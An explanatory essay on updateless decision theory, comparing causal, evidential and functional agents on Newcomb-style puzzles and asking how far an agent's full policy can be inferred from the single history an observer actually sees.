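# Updateless policies and the branches that never occur: what an agent's behaviour can reveal

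## What makes a decision theory updateless?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what will follow. In nearly all versions, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. This sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent chooses the option with the highest one. The versions differ in which probabilities they use.

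An agent ordinarily revises its probabilities when it observes something, and then chooses. An updateless agent works out which plan looked best before it observed anything, and does what that plan prescribes for what it now sees. In most everyday problems, both procedures lead to the same act. They lead to different acts in a small family of puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent would do in one situation and pays it in another based on that prediction.

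Suppose a guard at a gate sees either a green lamp or a red lamp, then opens the gate or keeps it shut. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make, including observations it never makes. The guard has four possible policies: always open, always keep shut, open only on green, and open only on red. A *branch* is one of the ways events could go from a given starting point. Here, the lamp turns green in one branch and red in another. A *history* is the sequence of observations and actions that actually occurs, such as a green lamp followed by an open gate. In that history, the guard's policy still has an entry for the red lamp, but the guard never uses it. With ten possible lamp colours instead of two, the guard would have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible policies.

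### Causal, evidential and functional agents

The two main schools of decision theory are the causal and the evidential, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus between them. An evidential agent picks the action *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the utility it should expect on learning that it does *a*. A causal agent picks the action with the highest E(U(*a*)), the utility it should expect if an outside intervention set its action to *a* and changed only that action and its effects.

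The difference shows in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and one that visibly holds $1,000. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. The causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. It therefore takes both.

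Functional decision theory is a newer alternative. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. It chooses the output that would have the best results wherever that function determines what happens, including in a predictor's model of the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and its predictor to two calculators working on the same sum, neither of which causes the other's answer. The functional agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as the evidential agent does. The two choose differently when a correlation does not come from a shared function. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. The evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The functional agent smokes, as the causal agent does, because the lesion does not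 compute anyone's decision.

A drawback of the theory is that the agent has to imagine a fixed function giving an output that it does not give, which is rather like imagining that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists yet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, calls these "logical counterfactuals" the theory's most problematic element.

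### Choosing the policy first

Updateless decision theory took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 19 March, Vladimir Nesov posted the puzzle now most closely tied to the theory, and on 13 August, Wei Dai posted the theory itself, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky credits the two men jointly with inventing it.

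Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. A conventional agent would use X to rule out some possible worlds and then rescale the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities. For each output Y, it considers how the possible worlds, which Dai models as programs, would run if S returned Y on input X. Worlds in which nothing depends on the answer to X don't affect the comparison because they turn out the same for every Y. A world in which someone simulates S on input X remains in the comparison, even when X proves that the agent is in a different world.

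In this first version, the agent chose an output for the input at hand. Dai soon replaced it with a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. To see why, suppose someone copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and pays each of them $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. A copy that thinks only about its own number has no reason to prefer A or B, and both copies may well pick A. If the agent chooses among policies, it can pick "A if 1, B if 2", and both copies get paid.

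McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised version down compactly. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every combined course E that the worlds it cares about might take, M(*f*, E) is the probability of that course if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is its utility. The agent keeps the mapping with the highest total, *f\**, and on receiving the input X it returns *f\**(X). The input enters only at this last step, when the weighing is already over.

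Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the same procedure "policy selection" and trace the idea back to the philosopher David Gauthier's work in the 1990s. They illustrate it with a blackmail case in which a researcher can predict how a stock-trading program will behave. The researcher is considering planting a virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and will plant it only if confident of being paid. If the program weighs its options after finding the virus, it will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher therefore plants the virus. A program that instead compares the policies "pay if infected" and "refuse if infected" will choose to refuse, so the researcher doesn't plant the virus.

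*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that an updateless agent differs from an ordinary one in evaluating policies instead of single actions and in not conditioning on its observation when it does so. Both changes are needed, because an agent that chose the best policy *given that the virus is already there* would still pay. An agent is therefore updateless when it chooses the action that belongs to the policy judged best before the observation, and *updateful* when it chooses the action judged best after taking the observation into account. Causal and evidential decision theory are updateful in their standard forms.

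### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised the case that isolates this difference. Omega, a predictor whose honesty and accuracy are beyond doubt, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails, and otherwise nothing. The agent hears of the arrangement only when Omega turns up to say that the coin has landed tails and to ask for the money. (Dai's version puts the request on heads, which changes nothing but the labels.)

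Only one entry in the agent's policy matters, namely what it does when Omega asks. Before the toss there are two branches of equal probability, and the two policies are worth

- paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. The causal agent refuses because handing over the money causes nothing good. The evidential agent also refuses, because once it knows that the coin fell tails, paying is evidence only that it is $100 poorer. The updateless agent pays. It uses the result of the coin toss to determine which entry of its policy to carry out, but not to choose the policy itself. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) illustrates this by treating the decision as acting on both the heads-universe and the tails-universe, with equal weight on each.

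Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is only as accurate as a moderately good judge of character. If a disposition to pay raises the chance of a favourable prediction by *d*, the paying policy gains 0.5 × *d* × $10,000 and loses 0.5 × $100, so it has the higher expected payoff when *d* exceeds one percentage point.

An updateless agent's choice still depends on its prior probabilities. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader proposed a rival being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega and not Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so the agent should choose to pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. The usual response is that the puzzle includes Omega but not No-mega. That is a fair point about the puzzle,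 but updatelessness doesn't supply the prior probabilities, and two updateless agents with different ones can answer Omega differently.

### Transparent Newcomb

The second standard case, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor puts the million there only if it predicts that the agent would leave the other $1,000 behind after seeing the million.

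The problem only makes sense if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing the million*. If it forecast just whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make every prediction false by taking one box when the million is missing and both when it is present. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more generally that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning its response to a given observation, and not on the act it ends up performing.

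When the agent can see that the box is full, the causal agent compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. The evidential agent now does the same. In the original problem the contents were hidden, and leaving the thousand was evidence that the box held the million. Once the agent can see the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents of either sort will seldom see a full box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, they should expect about $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the thousand if it sees the million, and to take it if the million is missing, should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

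Functional decision theory in its usual form counts as updateless, but it also takes an unusual view of the agent's own decision, and either feature might explain the functional agent's behaviour in these cases. To separate the two, MacDermott and colleagues combined updateful and updateless choice with each of the three ways of evaluating an option. They also added a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

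| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Dilemma with an identical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
| Causal, updateful | both boxes | both boxes | defects |
| Functional, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperates |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defects |
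| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperates |

In the transparent case, the answer depends only on whether the agent is updateless. Being updateless makes no difference in the dilemma with an identical agent, because neither player observes anything before choosing.

### Should the agent pay?

Hardly anyone disputes that an agent that can bind itself before the coin toss should do so. *Counterfactual Mugging*, LessWrong's reference entry on the puzzle, places the whole dispute in the case where the agent had not bound itself beforehand.

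The main argument for paying starts from that agreement. Causal and evidential agents would have welcomed the deal had they heard of it in time, yet they refuse when Omega asks, even though their goals have not changed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this reversal as dynamic inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing the transparent boxes, argue that if it is rational to commit to an action, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed, which saves the effort of arranging a commitment for every predicament. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that selects policies can always choose to respond to its observations in the ordinary way, whereas an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always do what a policy-selecting agent does. This extra freedom can only benefit the policy-selecting agent, provided that one judges the results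 from the standpoint before the observation, but opponents dispute the use of that standpoint.

The main reason for refusing is that the coin has already landed, so the agent gets nothing for its $100. Nesov stipulates that the offer is unique, that Omega will never return, and that the agent should assume there is no appreciable share of parallel worlds in which the coin fell heads and another version of it got rich. This leaves "only counterfactual benefit". The refuser answers the argument that the agent would have committed itself to paying by pointing out that it made no commitment. Nesov illustrates a commitment with a contract to forfeit $1,000 if the agent ever turns Omega down. Under that contract, refusing would cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even a causal agent would pay. The puzzle includes no such contract, and a good reason to have signed one earlier does not put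 a $1,000 penalty on refusing now.

Some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency and call it rational. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce among them, and object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standards, its followers should abandon it at the first opportunity.

The case for ignoring the observation is easier to make with the transparent boxes than with the mugging. LessWrong's entry distinguishes problems in which an updateless agent does better in the situation it faces from problems in which another possible self gets the benefit, and it puts the mugging in the second group. An agent that leaves the $1,000 beside a full box gets a million dollars, which it was offered because it is the kind of agent that leaves the $1,000, whereas an agent that pays Omega on tails loses $100. People still disagree about the transparent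 boxes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, argues that the rational choice is to take both because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, though it grants that nearly all the one-boxers leave with a million.

Defenders of paying have also proposed an altered version of the mugging, which the LessWrong entry calls the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 however the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin fallen the other way. An updateless agent gains $9,900 whichever way the coin falls, and an updateful agent gains nothing. This is a problem for anyone who holds that an agent may always disregard branches it knows did not occur, because doing so here loses the agent money in the branch it is in. But it does not show that an agent must pay in the original puzzle. An agent could consistently pay in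 the altered version, because it receives the $10,000 in the same branch where it pays, and refuse in the original, where the reward exists only in the branch that did not occur.

Both sides agree that a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in expectation before the toss, and that paying loses $100 once the coin has landed tails. They disagree about which figure a rational agent should act on in the tails branch, and no further fact about coins or predictors seems likely to settle that. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes taking the question out of decision theory and treating payment as a way of cooperating with one's past self. That may well make paying easier to accept, though it probably won't persuade someone who feels no obligation to a past self that never heard of Omega.

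### One input out of many

Updateless and updateful agents differ in what they would do, so an outsider might hope to tell them apart by watching. This is difficult because calling an agent updateless is a claim about its whole policy, meaning the actions it selects for every input it could receive. Yudkowsky describes the problems that an updateless theory can fairly be expected to handle as those in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any kind of sense input, whereas an updateful theory need only handle those in which the payoff depends on behaviour given the input that actually arrives.

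An observer sees the agent receive one input and produce one output. If the coin lands heads, Omega never asks for the $100, so the agent never uses the policy entry that distinguishes an updateless agent from a causal or evidential one. The agent may have settled on an answer for tails, and Omega may have known it, but the agent never gives it.

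## How much of a policy can one history show?

If an agent could make any of *n* observations and has *k* actions to choose from after each, there are *k*ⁿ possible policies. An onlooker who sees the agent make one observation and act on it learns one entry of the policy. The other *n* − 1 entries could still be anything, which leaves *k*ⁿ⁻¹ policies. For the guard with ten lamp colours, a green lamp followed by an open gate cuts 1,024 policies to 512 but leaves nine entries unknown. With a hundred colours, one night would also halve the number of policies, but 99 entries would remain unknown.

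For simplicity, the count assumes that the onlooker knows what the agent observed, that the agent does not choose at random, and that it has a definite entry for every observation, though this last assumption is open to dispute. In practice, entries are also often related. A guard who opens the gate on green will probably open it on a slightly paler green, and an onlooker who assumes this can work out more than one entry from a single night. But that assumption comes from what the onlooker already knows about guards, not from what happened that night.

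The count also assumes that the lamp's colour doesn't depend on the guard's policy. This assumption matters more for decision theory, because when a predictor sets up the situation, the agent's policy helps determine what the agent observes. An agent with a certain policy may then never encounter the one observation where its response would be revealing.

### When the policy affects what the agent sees

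With the transparent boxes, the agent sees either a full box or an empty one and has two possible actions in each case, so there are four policies. The table assumes that the predictor never errs. The predictor supplies the million only to an agent that would leave the other $1,000 behind if it saw the box full.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | History | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
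| takes one | takes one | full box, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | full box, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes one | empty box, takes one | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | empty box, takes both | $1,000 |

With a perfect predictor, the four policies give three histories. None of them is "full box, takes both", so no agent ever collects the $1,001,000. That missing history is the one that would reveal an updateful agent, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, discusses an agent in that position. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares reckon that an agent inclined to take both will find the box empty in 99 cases out of 100.

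The two policies that leave the $1,000 beside a full box produce the same history. They differ only in what the agent would do with an empty box, which it never meets under either policy. Game theorists have long dealt with pairs like this. They define a strategy as giving an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. The *path of play* is the series of points that the players actually reach. Two strategies that differ only off this path produce the same play, so nobody can tell them apart from a record of it.

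Updateless decision theory doesn't distinguish between these two policies either, since both are worth $1,000,000. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent will sometimes face an empty box, and a policy of taking both boxes then is worth an extra $10. With a perfect predictor, though, an observer who was certain that the agent was updateless couldn't deduce what it would do if it faced an empty box.

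In one respect the transparent boxes are unlike an ordinary game. Take an agent that would take both boxes whatever it saw. It finds the box empty, so its entry for a full box lies off the path. In an ordinary game, with the other players' strategies held fixed, changing such an entry would leave the play as it was. Here, changing it to "takes one" puts a million dollars in the box, because the predictor responds to the entry even though the agent never uses it. (A condition called pseudocausality excludes problems in which an agent could do better by changing only entries of this kind.)

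Parfit's hitchhiker works in the same way. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a causal agent gains nothing by paying, and an evidential agent would count paying as bad news. Both can foresee that they would not pay, so neither can honestly promise the money, and the driver nearly always leaves them to die. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to the transparent boxes, with arrival in the city in place of the full box. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved the agent's life.

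An observer at the cash machine would overestimate how many hitchhikers are disposed to pay. Suppose that 10,000 ask for a lift, that half would pay and half wouldn't, and that the driver misjudges 1% of each group. She brings 4,950 payers and 50 non-payers to the city. The observer sees 99% of arrivals pay, although only half of all the hitchhikers would. Watching more arrivals wouldn't correct the figure, because the driver chooses passengers by whether she expects them to pay.

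In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for the money only if a fair coin lands tails. The toss doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so payers and refusers are equally likely to be asked. An observer sees the choices of only about half the agents, but that half is a representative sample. If 30% of the agents asked in a large group pay, then about 30% of those who weren't asked would have paid too.

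### Refusals that nobody sees

The updateful choice is never observed in the box and hitchhiker cases, but with blackmail it is the updateless choice that goes unobserved. In the case of the stock-trading program and the virus, which Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, an updateful program visibly hands over the $100 million. The researcher never attacks an updateless program, so it never has anything to refuse, and its history is the same as that of a program nobody ever thought of blackmailing.

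Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version in which the blackmailer sometimes mispredicts the agent. She holds a secret that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out, and she can set a computer program to publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000. She does this only if she expects the agent to pay, but she has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000, because she always threatens an agent that would pay. A policy of refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. An agent using functional decision theory therefore refuses, even after it has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer misjudged it.

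Refusing and paying cost the same when the blackmailer's error rate is 0.1%. Below that rate, refusing is the functional agent's better policy, but fewer than one refuser in a thousand receives a threat, so observers could rarely see the agent refuse. Above that rate, a refuser would receive threats more often, but the functional agent's better policy is to pay, and its payment looks the same as an updateful agent's.

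In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, called evidential blackmail, both payers and refusers can show their choice, but in different circumstances. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the program would respond to a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains all this but not which case applies. A program that would pay has a 99.6% chance of getting the message, and one that would refuse has a 0.4% chance, so payers are 249 times as likely to show their choice.

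An evidential agent pays, because once the message has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying does nothing to prevent one. A refusal would therefore rule out an evidential agent but wouldn't show whether the agent was causal or functional. Yudkowsky and Soares, who retell the case with a termite infestation in place of the scandal, point out that causal and functional agents refuse for different reasons. A causal agent thinks that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would still have had termites, whereas a functional agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter.

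### The bomb in the left-hand box

The most extreme case comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which uses it to argue that the theory gives bizarre advice. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

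Causal and evidential agents take Right. According to MacAskill, the agent should take Left under functional decision theory, because an agent that would take Left almost certainly finds no bomb there and saves $100. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that he thinks any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each action would bring should choose the action with the highest payoff.

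An agent that would take Left with the bomb in view has the chance to do so about once in 10²⁴ trials. At one trial per second, the average wait would be more than two million times the present age of the universe. In practically every trial, this agent finds Left empty and takes it for free, as anyone would. An agent that would take Right sees the bomb and pays $100 in practically every trial. An observer could watch the first agent take an empty Left many times and would almost certainly never see it make the choice that MacAskill finds absurd.

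Even a functional or updateless agent need not take Left. A policy of taking Right costs $100, and a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ times the amount the agent would pay to avoid burning to death. Left is the better policy only if that amount is below $10²⁶. If no sum of money would make up for such a death, the agent takes Right under either kind of theory, and an observer can't learn from that choice which kind it follows.

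Abram Demski, a researcher who defends the updateless approach, replied to MacAskill that the agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour, and the loss doesn't make it a bad bet. In game-tree terms, he said, taking Left is part of the best strategy for the whole game, while taking Right is best only within a *subgame*, the part of the game that remains once the agent sees the bomb. MacAskill judges the act by its result in the history where the agent performs it, whereas Demski judges it by its contribution to the average over all histories, to which this one adds almost nothing. They disagree in the same way over counterfactual mugging. The updateless side looks worse here because the loss is a painful death instead of $100, though that loss is also far less likely.

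Another participant in the discussion with Demski noticed that MacAskill's description doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. Suppose the simulation showed Left without a bomb. Any sensible agent takes a free box with no bomb in it, so the predictor should have expected Left, and a bomb can be there only because she made a mistake. The agent's response to seeing a bomb then has no influence on the prediction, so an updateless agent takes Right like everyone else. The two kinds of agent differ only if the simulation showed a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stating that Omega predicted the choice the agent would make on seeing a bomb in Left. An observer therefore can't interpret the agent's choice from the boxes alone, without knowing which entry in the agent's policy the predictor consulted.

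### What the payout reveals

The predictor's own behaviour is part of the history too, and it carries information about entries that the agent doesn't use. The clearest example is the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for money on either result of the coin and rewards an agent that would have paid on the other. Suppose that the coin lands heads and that Omega never errs. The agent's gain or loss depends on its policy:

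- pay on heads and on tails: $9,900 gained
- pay on heads only: $100 lost
- pay on tails only: $10,000 gained
- never pay: nothing gained or lost

Each of the four policies leads to a different result, so a single history reveals the complete policy. The observer sees the heads entry in what the agent does and can work out the tails entry from what Omega does.

Chris Leong, one of two people who came up with the problem independently, later revised it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega flips the coin, predicts what the agent would have done on the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the arrangement and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope, and if the prediction is a refusal, it does the agent $1 million worth of damage. The envelope records the entry for the branch that didn't occur, and an observer can read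 it. An observer might have guessed the contents anyway, because heads and tails differ only in label here and an agent that pays on one has little reason to refuse on the other. If Omega charged more on tails, that guess would be less safe and the envelope would be more useful.

When the predictor is fallible, its behaviour changes the probabilities without settling the matter. Return to the transparent boxes, with an error rate of 1%, and suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the agent would take both from a full box. The predictor then leaves the box empty. This happens 99% of the time to agents that would take both and 1% of the time to agents that would leave the $1,000. The probability that the agent would take both is now

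(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

If the observer had started at 0.1, the same calculation would give 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92. Starting from 0.01, it would give exactly 0.5. An empty box multiplies the odds by 99 in each case, so an observer who began with good reason to think the agent would leave the $1,000 may end up undecided.

The same goes for counterfactual mugging after heads. The agent does nothing, but Omega either pays the $10,000 or doesn't, and if Omega predicts accurately, the outcome is strong evidence of what the agent would have done on tails. With a poor predictor, the evidence can be very weak even when paying is still the better policy. Suppose Omega rewards 51% of payers and 49% of refusers. An updateless agent still pays, because paying is the better policy when the gap is more than one percentage point. But an observer who sees Omega hand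 over the reward should raise their probability that the agent is a payer only from 0.5 to 0.51.

This kind of evidence depends on the predictor's access to the agent's policy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two calculators, an onlooker who sees one calculator's answer can be fairly sure of the other's. A payout supports the same sort of inference if the predictor has run an accurate model of the agent, though the observer is then relying on the predictor's examination of the agent. The rule behind the payout also matters, because No-mega, the rival that rewards agents for refusing Omega, would give the same $10,000 to an agent with the opposite disposition.

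MacAskill lists ways of predicting that involve no model of the agent's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might check only where the agent comes from. Such a predictor could do better than chance across a mixed crowd. But an observer who already knows that the agent is Scottish learns nothing more from a full box, because every Scot gets one, including any who would take both boxes. The observer can learn about this particular agent from the payout only as far as the predictor's method distinguishes one Scot from another.

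The predictor's error rate with the transparent boxes is also hard to check. When the predictor expects an agent to leave the $1,000, it fills the box, and the agent's choice shows whether the prediction was right. When it expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty, and the agent never faces the full box that the prediction was about. A long record of play would therefore show how often a full box goes to an agent that takes both, but not how often an empty box goes to an agent that would have left the $1,000, a rate the calculation above puts at 1%. To estimate that rate, someone would have to fill some of the boxes regardless of the prediction. The error rate in counterfactual mugging is easier to check. Omega could write down a prediction before every request on tails, and the observer could compare it with what the agent does. Since the coin is fair, the error rate on tails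 should be a good guide to the error rate on heads.

### When the agent's beliefs and goals are unknown

So far the observer has known what the agent wants and what it believes about its situation. Without that knowledge, the observer can learn very little even from the entries that the agent does use. Zambrano (2004) proved an extreme result of this kind in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*. That theory holds that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to their own beliefs.

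In Zambrano's setting, an agent chooses an action on each of an infinite series of dates and observes the condition of its environment after each choice. There are at least two actions, and at least as many conditions as actions. An analyst knows which actions and conditions are possible and sees the complete sequence of both, but knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs. A strategy specifies an action for every possible finite history, and it is consistent with the sequence if it yields the observed action on every date. Zambrano proves that for any sequence, some consistent strategy maximises expected utility for some beliefs, discount factor (the weight the agent gives to later payoffs) and utility function. The theorem excludes the trivial solution in which the agent's actions make no difference to its payoff.

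His example is a person who either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, on days that turn out rainy or sunny. The person's utility is 1 for carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. The analyst supposes that the person gave rain a probability of 3/4 whenever they carried the umbrella, and gave sun a probability of 3/4 whenever they left it. Every choice then has an expected utility of 3/4, against 1/4 for the alternative, whatever the actual weather. Even someone who carries an umbrella on every sunny day and never in the rain counts as maximising expected utility, because the analyst can attribute bad forecasts to them.

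A strategy in this sense also specifies responses to far more histories than any record can show. With two actions and two kinds of weather, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 histories that might precede one of the first ten choices, and ten days of observation show the person's response to ten of them.

Zambrano's construction is relevant to updateless agents, though he doesn't discuss them. In it, the weather doesn't depend on the person's strategy, and no one predicts what the person will do. In such problems, the plan that looks best beforehand includes the action that looks best on the day. The beliefs and goals that make a sequence of actions reasonable for an updateful agent therefore make it reasonable for an updateless one too. An analyst who knows nothing about the agent's beliefs or goals can't rule out either kind of agent, however long the sequence is.

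The same problem arises with a single payment to Omega. An updateless agent pays the $100 on tails, but so does an updateful agent that expects Omega to come back with a better offer, or one that likes giving money to strangers. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that the offer is unique, but an actual agent may not believe that.

Zambrano calls his result an extreme benchmark, since analysts usually know something about the people they study. Some kinds of knowledge don't help, such as knowing that the person regards the order of sunny and rainy days as irrelevant. The person could still be certain from the start of one particular chance of rain, and indifferent at that chance between carrying the umbrella and leaving it, so any sequence of choices is still possible. The result fails if the analyst also knows that the person began by giving some weight to every long-run chance of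 rain between 0 and 1. Such a person's forecasts must approach the frequency of rain they see, so the analyst can no longer freely invent a new forecast for each day.

Zambrano cites two results about even shorter records. Lo showed in 2000 that an analyst who sees only one choice from a finite set of options cannot distinguish expected-utility theory from any rival theory that satisfies a mild condition about preferring better outcomes. Epstein pointed out the same year that refuting expected-utility theory requires choices from at least two different sets of options, made while the person holds the same beliefs. An agent that meets Omega once, on tails, makes only one such choice, between paying and refusing.

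## Is there a fact about what the agent would do in a branch that never occurs?

When Omega's coin lands heads, Omega never asks for the $100, so an observer cannot see what the agent would have answered. The policy's entry for the branch where Omega asks may still be a definite fact that nobody knows, like the number of people who crossed London Bridge on 1 May 1700. Or there may be no fact to know, as with the number of Hamlet's aunts, which Shakespeare never specified.

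When the coin lands heads, Omega runs a calculation about what the agent would have done after tails and pays according to the result. Omega can do this whether or not there is a fact about what the agent would have done, but the result can be right or wrong only if there is such a fact.

Writing down an agent's policy assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do in a branch that never occurs. "A(tails) = pay" treats the agent as a function that has a value at tails however the coin lands. A bare logical conditional doesn't capture this, because when the coin lands heads, "if the coin lands tails, the agent pays" and "if the coin lands tails, the agent refuses" are both automatically true. A conditional probability doesn't capture it either, because on the usual definition the probability that the agent pays given tails is undefined when tails has probability zero. Updateless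 decision theory uses the functional form, so it assumes from the start that the function has values for branches that never occur, which is easiest to defend when the agent is a computer program.

### Running the program

Dai's agent is a program, S. If S is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output, its answer to the tails message is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a decision function's output on a given input is logically necessary. After the coin lands heads, an observer with a copy of S can give it the message that Omega would have sent after tails and see its answer. If the program is short enough, the observer can work out the answer from the code without running it.

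This works only if the observer supplies the whole input, including any memory, clock readings or random numbers the program consults. The program must also finish. Some programs run forever on some inputs, and for those inputs the entry doesn't exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will finish on a given input, so an observer watching a long run may be unable to tell whether the entry doesn't exist or the program just needs more time.

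The question of what S outputs on a different input is much easier than the one a functional agent has to ask about itself. The observer wants to know what S returns on "tails" when it has in fact received "heads", which involves no contradiction. The functional agent has to suppose that S returns "refuse" on an input for which it in fact returns "pay". Kocurek discusses this problem of logical counterfactuals in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which is false but possible. An observer who only wants to know S's full policy doesn't need to settle that dispute.

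The code can also show how the agent arrives at its entries. One program might contain a line that returns "pay" whenever Omega asks. Another might compare all the policies by their expected value before the toss and return "pay" because the best policy requires it. Only the second program is updateless, but running both on Omega's request would not reveal this difference, because they give the same answer.

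A trained language model is also a program, consisting of a large set of numbers and instructions for applying them. If those numbers, the input and any random choices are fixed, so is the output, apart from small differences in how machines do the arithmetic. But nobody can read the output off the numbers the way they might read it off a line of code, so in practice an observer has to run the model on several inputs. If the system keeps learning while in use, what it would do on tails may also change from one day to the next, so the question has an answer only for a stated time.

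A person has no code that an observer could copy and run. It is also unclear how much of a person to hold fixed while changing what they see, since mood, fatigue and memory all influence a choice. Arguments that there is a fact about what a person would do in a branch that never occurs therefore usually appeal to dispositions.

### Dispositions that never show

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to give a certain response (breaking) to a certain trigger (a blow). An entry in a policy seems to be a disposition too, with an observation as the trigger and an action as the response. On what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, a thing has a disposition exactly when it would give the response if the trigger occurred. If that analysis were right, calling a glass fragile and calling an agent a would-be payer would be the same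 kind of claim, each about what would happen if the trigger occurred.

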